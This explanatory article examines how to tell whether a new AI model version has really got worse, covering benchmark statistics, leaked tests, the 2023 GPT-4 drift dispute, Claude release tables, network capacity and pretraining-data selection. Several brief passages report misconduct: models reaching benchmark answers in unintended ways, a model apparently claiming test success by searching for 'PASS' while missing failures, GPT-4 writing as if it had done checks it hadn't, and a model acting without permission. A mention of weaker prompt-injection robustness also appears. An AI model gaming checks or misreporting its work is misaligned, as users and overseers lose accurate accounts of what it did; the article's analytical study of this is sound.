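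The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 benchmarks, each test must be significant at the 0.25% level, which raises the threshold for χ² from 3.84 to about 9.1. The example would then need a split of 48 to 22 to be significant. A threshold this strict misses many real but modest losses, so a practical approach is to use the first round only to pick out benchmarks that may have got worse, then test those on new items. If three benchmarks remain, the 5% is divided by three instead of 20.

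### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, as they do on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Opus 4.8 averaged 93.6% over 25 runs, and Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* gives 94.2% for Opus 4.7. The official score therefore fell by 0.6 points, or about one question. Each model misses only about 12 or 13 questions, and if a few of those have wrong answer keys, a better model could score lower.

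A model's score is too high if the answers to the test were in its training data or if it can find them online during the test. When such a leak affects only the old version, the new one appears to have got worse. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73%. According to the changelog of its *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, an improved check had found three more cases in which the model reached the answer in an unintended way. Some public test items from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, had been in the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) replaced the public scores with scores on puzzles that the benchmark's makers don't publish.

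Testers can guard against leaks by using items written after the training data ends. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic used research mathematics problems from March and April 2026. If an old version does much better on public items than on new ones of the same difficulty, its public score is a poor baseline.

### Reading the failed answers

If a decline remains after these checks, someone should read the new version's answers that were marked wrong on items the old version got right. Some will be real mistakes. Others will be refusals, answers cut off by a limit, correct answers in the wrong format, or answers that the judge misread.

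Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* quotes Lech Mazur's independent benchmarks, in which Opus 4.7 lost points both by refusing to answer and by answering less accurately. It refused more than half of a set of word-grouping puzzles, which accounts for most of its drop on that test. On the puzzles it did answer, it scored 90.9%, against 94.7% for Opus 4.6, though that comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same puzzles. On a test of generalising from examples, its score fell from 80.6 to 72.8 with no refusals, so that drop is more likely to reflect a lost ability.

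### The ChatGPT dispute of 2023

The best-known argument about lost abilities and changed behaviour began in July 2023. Many users were already convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and OpenAI had denied degrading it. Chen and colleagues then published a comparison of the March and June versions, in which GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse at recognising prime numbers and writing code that runs.

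Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper showed a change in behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt) but not a loss of capability. All 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "composite". The code test checked only whether an answer ran unedited, so an answer with extra text around the code counted as a failure.

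Chen and colleagues revised the paper in October, and the new results on code supported the critics. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests had dropped from 52% to 10%, but when the researchers removed the extra non-code text, it rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to give only code.

The results on prime numbers were harder to interpret. On 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4 still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite. A score of 84% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had found all the versions "equally awful". The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites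 between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could evidently identify numbers that were even or ended in 5, but it often wrote as if it had done the longer checks when it hadn't.

It is unclear whether the June version lost even that modest skill. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June because the June version ignored the instruction to work step by step. Without that instruction, the March version also scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage came from writing out the steps. Testing the June version with a prompt that got it to do the same would have settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly concluded that the July paper showed "no evidence of capability degradation", but this did not prove that the ability was still there. They also argued that capabilities come from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly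 changes behaviour. That argument is weaker today because developers now build much of a model's reasoning skill after pretraining.

The distinction between lost capability and changed behaviour was little comfort to people who had built software on GPT-4. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described how an application can start to malfunction when its underlying model changes without notice. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour can hurt users just as much.

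### Declines in official release tables

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, is a good modern case because Anthropic published its losses along with its gains. The coding score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. The scores that fell, as the summary of the 232-page card lists them, were these:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, 10 million tokens | 83.7% | 79.3% |
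| DeepSearchQA (multi-step web research) | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| MRCR v2, 256,000 tokens | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | 78.3% | 32.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 93.0% | 92.0% |

The overall index gives no hint of this. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* puts the new model at 157 and its predecessor at 156.

**BrowseComp.** The table gives only total scores, but these are enough to calculate a minimum for McNemar's χ². Out of 1,266 questions, Opus 4.6 missed about 206 and Opus 4.7 about 262, or 56 more. Opus 4.7 can have gained at most the 206 questions that Opus 4.6 missed and lost at most the 262 that it missed itself, so at most 468 results changed. χ² is therefore at least 56²/468, or about 6.7, which passes the ordinary threshold if each score comes from one full run. Correcting for the 14 benchmarks in the launch chart raises the threshold to about 8.5, which the drop passes if fewer than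 about 370 results changed. That is likely, because about 380 would have changed if the two versions' successes had been unrelated, and hard questions tend to be hard for both, which reduces the number of changes.

Anthropic explained the loss by saying that Opus 4.6 made better use of large token budgets. This mostly restates the loss, and the new way of splitting text into tokens may have meant that the same budget held less text for Opus 4.7. Anthropic later improved its list of blocked websites, changed how the models handle long sessions, and reran the older models for the Opus 4.8 card, getting different results from those it had published. It also had to correct its BrowseComp chart for Claude Sonnet 5 within days. Schmalbach reports in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* that the original chart used a simpler method that underestimated the model. Sonnet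 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8 after the correction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026).

The decline on DeepSearchQA disappeared when Anthropic reran the test with one million tokens and no summarising of earlier context. Opus 4.6 scored 88.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 89.4%, each with an uncertainty of 1.8 points. The change of set-up lowered Opus 4.6's score by 2.6 points and raised Opus 4.7's by 0.3. The original gap of 2.2 points was also small enough to be noise if one treats the two scores as separate samples.

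MRCR tests whether a model can find a particular passage among several similar ones in a very long text. A fall of 33 or 46 points is too large to need a significance test. As Mowshowitz understands it, Opus 4.6 did well by using a very large fixed budget for reasoning, which Opus 4.7 no longer supports. If so, Opus 4.7 may still have the ability, but users have no setting that brings it out. Running Opus 4.6 without its large budget would show how much of the gap the budget explains.

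Boris Cherny, who works on Claude at Anthropic, said the company was phasing out MRCR because it relies on distractors that people rarely meet in practice. He preferred GraphWalks, in which the model has to trace links through a network that fills its input. Anthropic had already left MRCR out of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, though it is also convenient for the company to drop a test on which its new model did badly. On GraphWalks, Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 76.9 to 61.1 on searches in 256,000 tokens, and by 40.3 to 16.3 in the longer version. It scored slightly lower, 93.6 against 95.4, on the easier task of finding a node's parents in 256,000 tokens. So the new version got worse at a particular kind of retrieval, at least under the available settings, while its handling of long inputs improved in other ways.

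**ARC-AGI-1.** A one-point drop near the top of the scale, in a table with several other benchmarks, is no evidence of anything.

The Opus 4.8 card, in May 2026, reported that the new model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file contains hidden instructions for the model. Anthropic added that its safeguards close the gap in practice, so the product stayed about as robust as before.

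Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter that sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and the product got worse, perhaps without any change in the model. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on APEX-SWE, the company's software benchmark, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from system logs, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on Mercor's benchmark of professional office work barely moved, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A filter that mistakes debugging for hacking could produce this pattern. But Opus 4.8 scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE, so the filter would have to redirect about half of all tasks to cause the whole drop, unless it mostly caught tasks that Opus 4.8 is especially bad at. A log of the redirected tasks would settle whether the filter caused the whole drop.

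### What user complaints can establish

When Opus 4.7 came out, a Reddit post calling it "a serious regression" got 2,300 upvotes within a day, according to Emergent. The long-context losses in Anthropic's own table suggest the complaint had some basis. Users can notice things that benchmarks don't cover, as they did with GPT-5.2's writing, and testers can use specific complaints to decide what to check.

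Complaints can't show how common a problem is, because satisfied users rarely post. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), which collected angry comments about Claude Fable 5.1, admits that such threads over-sample annoyed people. Complaints also can't show what caused a problem. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports users' suspicion that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude and the company's denial that it had made changes to free up computing power, but neither is a measurement. Some early trouble with Opus 4.7 came from a bug that inserted malware warnings where they didn't belong, and Mowshowitz understood that Anthropic had since fixed it. Users' expectations also change. Willison (2023) thought people were probably seeing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off.

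Testing the same model repeatedly can separate some of these explanations. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports coding tests every four hours and daily tests of reasoning and tool use. On 2 December, Fable 5.1 had a steady score of 93 out of 100, give or take 2.2. That is evidence against a recent drop in those abilities, but the angriest comment in the September threads complained instead that the model kept acting without permission and answered yes-or-no questions with five paragraphs.

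Another user complained that Opus 4.8 and later versions searched the output of software tests for the word "PASS" and so missed four failures. This complaint is specific enough to check by building fifty small projects with a few failing tests in each, running Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on all of them several times, and counting how often each version reports success.

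## Checking whether a network is too small for everything asked of it

A decline that remains after those checks may be due to a capacity limit. That would be the most expensive cause to fix, because the only remedy is a larger network, which costs more to train and run. Researchers have measured capacity fairly precisely for stored facts but much less precisely for skills.

### Filling a network with random data

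To find out how much a network can hold, researchers train it on data that have a known size in bits and contain no patterns. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a string carries 704. No rule connects one string to another, so a network that predicts a string better than chance must have stored something about it. For N strings of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the amount stored is

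stored bits = N · S · log₂ V + Σ log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the trained network gives to string x, and the sum covers all N strings. An untrained network gives each string a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, so the two terms cancel. A network that has memorised every string gives each a probability of 1, and all the bits count.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The number of bits the networks stored rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter regardless of network size. A network with a million parameters could therefore hold roughly 5,100 strings. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did not add capacity.

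Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with facts written in ordinary English. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The employer determines the place of work, and the other five facts carry about 47 bits per person. From a network's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes and shapes of network when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

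The number of bits stored per parameter varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to a different family of Transformers, the network design behind nearly all language models, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could perfectly memorise a list of random facts, tuning the training settings carefully and showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The width of the network, meaning the length of the vectors it computes with, had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the network also needs a table with one row for every person or place it knows about, and this table grows with the list. For the longest list, 49,920 facts, the table held 99% of the parameters. Counting all parameters, including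 the table, Basareh and colleagues measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six longest lists, close to the figure of 2 from the biographies.

A model with 8 billion parameters would have a capacity of 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) at 3.6 bits per parameter, 16 billion at 2 bits, and 6.4 billion at 0.8 bits. None of these is a proven maximum. Morris and colleagues call their figure of 3.6 bits a lower bound, because training may not find the best parameter values. The only certain upper limit is the size of the parameters, which is 128 billion bits at 16 bits each.

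Even the highest estimate of capacity is small compared with the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves it one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't have kept more than a tiny fraction of that text word for word. Useful knowledge takes up much less space than text does. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of it, which would fit in 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each. At the same 2 bits per parameter, ten million new facts of 50 bits each would use about 3% of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. However, nobody can tell from a trained model how much of its capacity is already in use.

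*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the number of facts a model recalls to estimate its parameter count when the developer keeps that count secret. This could help determine whether GPT-5.2 is a smaller network than GPT-4.5. But the method would underestimate the size of a model whose training data included the facts less often.

### Why facts take up more room than skills

Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's, so each new birthday needs its own bits. A single skill can cover any number of cases. A lookup table for adding every pair of six-digit numbers would have 810 billion entries of about 21 bits each. That is 17 trillion bits, around 600 times what the 8-billion-parameter model could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. But a short procedure for adding digits and carrying gives all the same answers.

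Basareh and colleagues tested a simple version of this difference. Some of their lists were structured, so that if a was a sibling of b, then b was also a sibling of a, or one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, memorising a structured list took a smaller network than memorising a random one. This was true only after thorough tuning. When the researchers adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, both kinds of list needed equally large networks.

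Something similar happens with real text. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on web text memorised individual passages until the networks reached capacity. With still more text, the networks memorised less of particular passages and began to get better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation the researchers mention is that a full network has to save space by storing general patterns that passages have in common. So if a developer's network reaches its capacity, it is likely to lose rare facts before widely used skills, and up to a point its general skills may improve.

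However, a network can store fewer facts for reasons other than a lack of room. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with useless text at a ratio of one useful token to seven useless ones. When each fact appeared 100 times, the network stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the useless text. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages shrank the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold. The same network could thus hold ten times as many facts as it had without the token, so its size had not been the limit.

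### Superposition and the gradual limit

A network represents what it has recognised in a text as a vector, a list of numbers. Researchers describe each feature it can recognise, such as "this word is French", as a direction in the space of these vectors. If the list has m numbers, only m directions can be at right angles to each other, but vastly more can be nearly so. A network can therefore store many more than m features, which researchers call superposition. However, reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so a typical overlap is about 0.03 for a vector of 1,000 numbers and 0.016 for one of 4,000.

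*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a toy network that compresses many features into a short vector and then reconstructs them. With strong superposition, the error was inversely proportional to the vector's length, largely regardless of how common each feature was. Language models with public parameters behave similarly, with error proportional to 1/width^0.91 (± 0.04 in the exponent). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the supporting measurements concern the models' output layer and do not establish why error falls with width in the rest of the network.

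If overlap is the cause, a network becomes crowded gradually. Each added feature makes the others slightly noisier, and widening the network reduces the noise for all of them. At the measured rate, doubling the width removes nearly half of the error that depends on width, but takes about four times as many parameters if the number of layers stays the same. Even when a network memorizes random strings, only the total stored levels off, and after that, doubling the number of strings leaves about half as many bits for each. A developer who trains a crowded network to code better is therefore more likely to see small losses on many benchmarks than to see one ability disappear.

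### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

People sometimes cite a 1996 theorem by David Wolpert as proof that every gain must come with a loss elsewhere. Wolpert proved that all learning methods are equally accurate on unseen examples when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose each answer is 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the right answers for some inputs and must guess the answer for a new one. Exactly half of the possible problems that agree with those examples have 0 as the new answer, so any guess is right in half of them and every learner averages 50%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David later proved that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly although another learner does it perfectly.

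A learner that beats 50% on code must therefore do worse than 50% on something else, but that can be a problem whose answers are pure noise, as nearly all possible problems are. Fewer than one in 500,000 long strings of random bits can be compressed by even 20 bits. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real datasets are compressible and share much of their structure, so one learner can do well on all of them and do badly only on problems that don't come up in practice. To test this, they turned tables of data about flight delays and clicks on adverts into images and fed them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned patterns that carried over to new cases, though the images had no spatial structure.

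The theorem would also hold for a network with unlimited parameters, because it concerns how much can be inferred from the examples about unseen cases. A network of 8 billion parameters may well have to give up some writing ability to code better, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. Testing this requires training networks of different sizes on the same tasks.

### Languages, speech and text in one network

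Researchers studied this problem early on in translation, where each language is a separate task that competes for the same parameters. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate between English and up to 15 other languages. They compared each model's error on one language pair with that of a same-sized model trained only on that pair. For a pair with 15 million example sentences, a fifth of the training data, sharing the network severely hurt performance at 11 and 44 million parameters. The harm disappeared at 176 million parameters, and at 704 million, training on the other languages reduced the error.

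When Shaham and colleagues kept the proportions between languages but cut the data to a quarter, a model with a quarter of the parameters behaved almost exactly as the larger one had, moving from help to harm at the same point. Capacity is a convincing explanation here because the result depended on the amount of data per parameter.

Even so, part of the harm came from the training method. Developers usually show a model rare languages more often than their share of the data, by an amount that depends on a setting called the sampling temperature, T. A language's share of training is proportional to its amount of data raised to the power 1/T. A language with 100 times as much data as another therefore gets 100 times the training at T = 1, but only 2.5 times as much at T = 5, the usual choice in earlier work. In the larger models, values of 1 or 2 were often better for common and rare languages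 alike, and Shaham and colleagues suspect that poor settings caused some of the severe interference reported earlier.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended the question to general language models, with 774 experiments on networks of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the error on each language with the formula

L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β,

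where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in that language. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. The exponent 0.11 means that each added language makes the network's limited size a bit more costly, and a larger N shrinks this cost. The exponent −0.04 means that the languages also help each other slightly, so that each needs less text of its own.

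By this formula, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text to serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them. If the languages had nothing in common, it would need four times as much of both. Shared structure seems to explain much of the difference, since languages with the same writing system interfered less with each other than those with different ones. Shaham and colleagues found that similarity hardly mattered once a language had plenty of data, so it may help only languages with little data.

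Very different kinds of data need larger networks before the cost disappears. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained networks on pairs drawn from text, code, images, speech and molecules. They modelled the error of a shared network as

L(shared) = average of the two separate errors − C + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where D is now the total data and the constants are specific to the pair. C is the benefit of whatever the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the cost of competition, which shrinks as the network and the data grow. Once C is larger than their sum, one shared network does better than two separate networks of the same size.

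Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted from runs with up to 6.7 billion parameters that speech and text would reach this point at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter network on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier as predicted. This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to existing data, though the number of parameters needed also depends on the amount of data. The smaller networks also learned unevenly. In a run with 2.7 billion parameters, the error on speech stayed flat for about 15,000 steps, and such pauses became rarer in larger networks.

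### Small models trained for one job

Developers often want a small model that is very good at one thing, and accept that it will lose others. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, started from Google's FlanT5 models and trained them on step-by-step solutions to arithmetic word problems written by a much larger OpenAI model. They then measured accuracy on new problems of that kind (the GSM8K benchmark) and on BigBench Hard, a mixed set of other reasoning tasks, with the models either answering directly or working step by step:

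| Parameters | Arithmetic | Other tasks, direct answer | Other tasks, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

Fu and colleagues took this as evidence that small models have limited capacity, which specialised training moves from general tasks to the target. The table supports this only weakly. The loss on direct answers was 21, 24, 37 and 28 points from the smallest model to the largest, so it did not shrink steadily with size. The largest model kept the biggest share of its original score, about 41%, but the step-by-step scores vanished at every size.

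Two other details suggest that limited capacity was not the cause. The step-by-step scores had already collapsed at the first checkpoint, while arithmetic was still improving slowly. If new knowledge were pushing out old, the two should have changed at about the same pace. The step-by-step scores also fell to zero on a suite that includes many multiple-choice questions, where guessing would do better. The models had probably stopped giving answers in the format the scoring required.

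The format of the training data mattered too. In a separate test, training only on questions without worked examples made the 3-billion-parameter model lose its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. When Fu and colleagues put worked examples before the training questions, a model of the same size kept that ability and also improved on questions without examples.

A study of code completion seems to give cleaner evidence of a capacity limit. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe to fine-tune two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to fill gaps in a program without inventing functions or variables. On Delulu, a benchmark that tests for such inventions, the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 45.7% to 58.5% and the 7-billion-parameter model from 42.8% to 61.4%. On general Python gaps that span several lines, the smaller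 model fell from 27.1% to 11.0%, while the larger rose from 16.1% to 22.9%. Erfanian and colleagues say the larger model had enough "slack" to learn the new task and keep the old one.

The percentages imply a test of 118 problems, on which the smaller model went from 32 correct answers to 13 and the larger from 19 to 27. At most 45 of the smaller model's results changed, so McNemar's χ² for its loss is at least 8.0 (19²/45), which makes the loss unlikely to be chance. The larger model's gain could be chance, because its χ² may be as low as 1.4.

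Part of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain came from learning when to stop. The original model often wrote the right lines and then carried on, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Erfanian and colleagues corrected for this by also scoring each answer after cutting it to the right number of lines. On a different benchmark, where the models fill in whole blocks of code, the corrected score fell less for the larger model (from 30.1% to 26.3%) than for the smaller one (from 30.9% to 24.5%).

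The training data also had a large effect. Nearly every training example was a single line of code, which may have taught the smaller model to keep its answers short. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 3.4% on the multi-line gaps when trained on 5,000 examples, and 0.8% when trained only on import statements, so its spare capacity did not protect it from a poor mix of training data. The 3-billion-parameter model, trained only on examples with invented method names, scored 21.2% on the multi-line gaps, almost twice its score after the full recipe. But it scored about six points lower on Delulu, so this was also a trade-off. Adding multi-line examples to the smaller model's full recipe would test whether it is large enough to do well on both, but Erfanian and colleagues do not report such a run.

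### Running the size test

These studies suggest a test for anyone who can train models. It uses one family of pretrained networks at two or three sizes, preferably each at least four times as large as the one before, such as 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters. At each size, the tester trains one copy with the new recipe and a control copy for the same length of time without the new task, repeating each run a few times with different random seeds. The loss in the old ability is the difference between the two copies' scores on it.

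Suppose coding practice lowers writing ability by 12 points at 1 billion parameters, 6 at 4 billion and 3 at 16 billion. A drop that shrinks like this suggests that the smaller networks lack capacity. Overlapping features would produce roughly this halving at each fourfold increase in parameters if the networks differed only in width. If the drops are instead 10, 11 and 10 points, a larger network won't help, and the developer should check the data, the training method or the way of measuring. Intermediate patterns, like the one in the code-completion study, are common and probably have more than one cause.

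Several things can make a small network look full when it isn't, the most important being too little training. Morris and colleagues trained every network for the same number of steps, so networks given the largest set, of eight million strings, saw each string only about 256 times. One network stored 1.98 million bits of that set but about 3.6 million bits of smaller ones, and the researchers expect longer training would have closed the gap. To rule this out, the tester should keep training the smallest model until its scores on both tasks stop improving.

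The settings also need tuning at each size, since Basareh and colleagues' results changed completely with a wider search. Using the largest model's data mixture for every size can also handicap the smallest model, because the best filtering of pretraining data varies with size. Larger models usually start from higher scores, so they have more points to lose. The drop should be reported both in points and as a share of the original score, since the two can rank the sizes differently, as they do in Fu and colleagues' results.

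Interference can also ease as networks grow, so the last step is to try to get the smallest network to reach both scores. The developer mixes examples of the old ability into the new training, tunes the settings again, and trains for longer. If that works, the problem was in the training, and the developer can avoid paying for a larger model. If repeated attempts fail and the same training method works at four times the size, a capacity limit is the best explanation.

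## How the choice of pretraining data moves scores apart

If a network has the capacity for two abilities but does badly at one, its pretraining data is the next thing to examine. Developers discard much of the web text they collect, and their rule for choosing what to keep determines which abilities the network practises. Two otherwise identical networks can therefore have different strengths before fine-tuning starts.

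### Choosing text that resembles a benchmark

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), a method that keeps the pretraining documents that most resemble the questions in a chosen set of benchmarks.

The method starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The researchers ran it on more than 14,000 benchmark examples and on a sample of ten million web documents, less than 0.1% of the pool. For each example they ranked the sampled documents by similarity, and they scored each document by its best rank. A page about cell division might rank 150th for a biology exam question and four-millionth for a question about furniture, and only the 150th place would count. Scoring documents by their average relevance to all examples instead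 lowered benchmark accuracy from 62.2% to 58.2%, perhaps because few pages help with every kind of question.

Comparing billions of documents with every example would take too much computing, so the researchers trained a small, fast classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample and ran it on the whole pool, keeping the best-scoring 10% of tokens. To be in the sample's top tenth, a document had to be among roughly the 200 closest matches, out of ten million, for at least one example.

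The main targets were ten standard benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while TriviaQA and WebQuestions test factual knowledge. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ contain science questions (this ARC is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense, and Lambada and WinoGrande test language understanding. BETR used almost only the practice examples that come with these benchmarks, and kept the scored questions separate.

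To see whether the benefit depended on scale, the researchers built 11 datasets from different pools and filters and trained 53 models on each. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. For each dataset, the researchers fitted error as a function of parameters and tokens, then converted error into accuracy. The resulting curves show how much computing it takes to reach a given score with each dataset.

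Models trained on text that BETR chose for the ten benchmarks needed only 21% of the computing that models trained on unfiltered text needed to reach the same performance. Compared with text from DCLM-Baseline, a strong general-purpose filter, the chosen text required 55% as much computing on one pool and 40% as much on another. The saving varied widely between benchmarks. Against unfiltered text, BETR cut the computing needed by a factor of 10.4 for ARC-Easy, 5.2 for MMLU and 1.8 for WinoGrande. Scores thus moved apart even when the filter targeted all ten benchmarks equally. The researchers suspect that matching text to benchmarks works best where the relevant information is in particular documents, as with science facts, and less well where almost any text provides practice.

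### Targeting one benchmark at a time

The clearest evidence of trade-offs comes from data filters aimed at a single benchmark. The researchers trained the same network of about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each time and changed only the filter's target. The table gives percent accuracy on three of the benchmarks and the average over all ten benchmarks.

| Text chosen to resemble | MMLU | TriviaQA | Lambada | Average of ten |
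|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 48.1 | 25.7 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 48.4 | 25.3 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| SciQ | 47.6 | 24.8 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 | 58.7 |
| WebQuestions | 28.1 | 41.8 | 63.1 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 68.2 | 54.1 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 17.3 | 65.0 | 53.5 |
| Lambada | 26.2 | 25.5 | 75.5 | 52.1 |
| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 21.7 | 75.7 | 54.6 |
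| All ten | 48.9 | 40.4 | 74.0 | 62.3 |

Each model scored best, or level with the best, on the benchmark its pretraining text resembled. The model trained on text resembling MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU but only 25.3 on TriviaQA, about half the TriviaQA score of the model trained on text resembling that benchmark.

Choosing pretraining text for one benchmark also helped on related benchmarks. Text chosen for any of the three science targets brought MMLU scores to about 48, and models trained on text chosen for WinoGrande did as well on Lambada as those trained on text chosen for Lambada. But models trained on text chosen for language understanding or common sense scored only 26 to 29 on MMLU, where random guessing among four options earns 25.

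Those very low MMLU scores may exaggerate the loss. Standard MMLU requires the model to answer with a letter, and a small model can know something about a subject without having learned to pick the right letter. The researchers found that scores in this format rise irregularly as models grow, and for their scaling curves they used a version in which the model judges the text of each option directly.

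### Which comparison shows a loss

Whether filtering the pretraining data for one benchmark harmed a model's other abilities depends on the baseline. The model trained on text selected for all ten benchmarks averaged 62.3, higher than every model trained on text selected for only one. The best of those single-benchmark models (TriviaQA) averaged 3.6 points lower, and the worst (Lambada) averaged 10.2 points lower.

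The model trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.0. The models targeted at HellaSwag, Lambada, PIQA, WebQuestions and WinoGrande had lower averages, and those targeted at the two ARC tests, SciQ, MMLU and TriviaQA had higher ones. The MMLU specialist's average was 0.9 points above the unfiltered model's, but that average includes MMLU itself, so a large gain there can hide losses on other benchmarks. Measuring how a filter affects other abilities requires leaving its target out of the average and reporting the other benchmarks separately.

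The joint model scored 4.1 points lower on MMLU than the MMLU specialist and 8.4 points lower on TriviaQA than the TriviaQA specialist. But it scored 40.4 on TriviaQA, above the 34 that a straight line between the specialists' results gives at its MMLU score of 48.9. All three models are on the Pareto frontier for these two benchmarks.

So one network could not match both specialists' scores, 53.0 on MMLU and 48.8 on TriviaQA, at least with this method and 140 billion tokens. The researchers also trained a network of the same size on ten times as much text, 1.4 trillion tokens chosen for all ten benchmarks. It scored 62.6 on MMLU, almost ten points above the specialist, and 47.9 on TriviaQA, within a point of the specialist. The trade-off therefore came from dividing a fixed amount of training between the two subjects, not from the network being too small to reach these scores.

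Training on subjects that sound valuable can also lower a model's average score. When the researchers chose web text that resembled code from GitHub, the average on the ten benchmarks fell from 56.0 to 52.3. Text resembling scientific papers from arXiv lowered it to 52.6, while text resembling a set of school mathematics problems raised it to 60.4. None of the ten benchmarks tests programming, so the GitHub result shows only that the code-like text taught the model less of what these ten measure, and the average would miss any gain in programming.

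### What happens on tests nobody targeted

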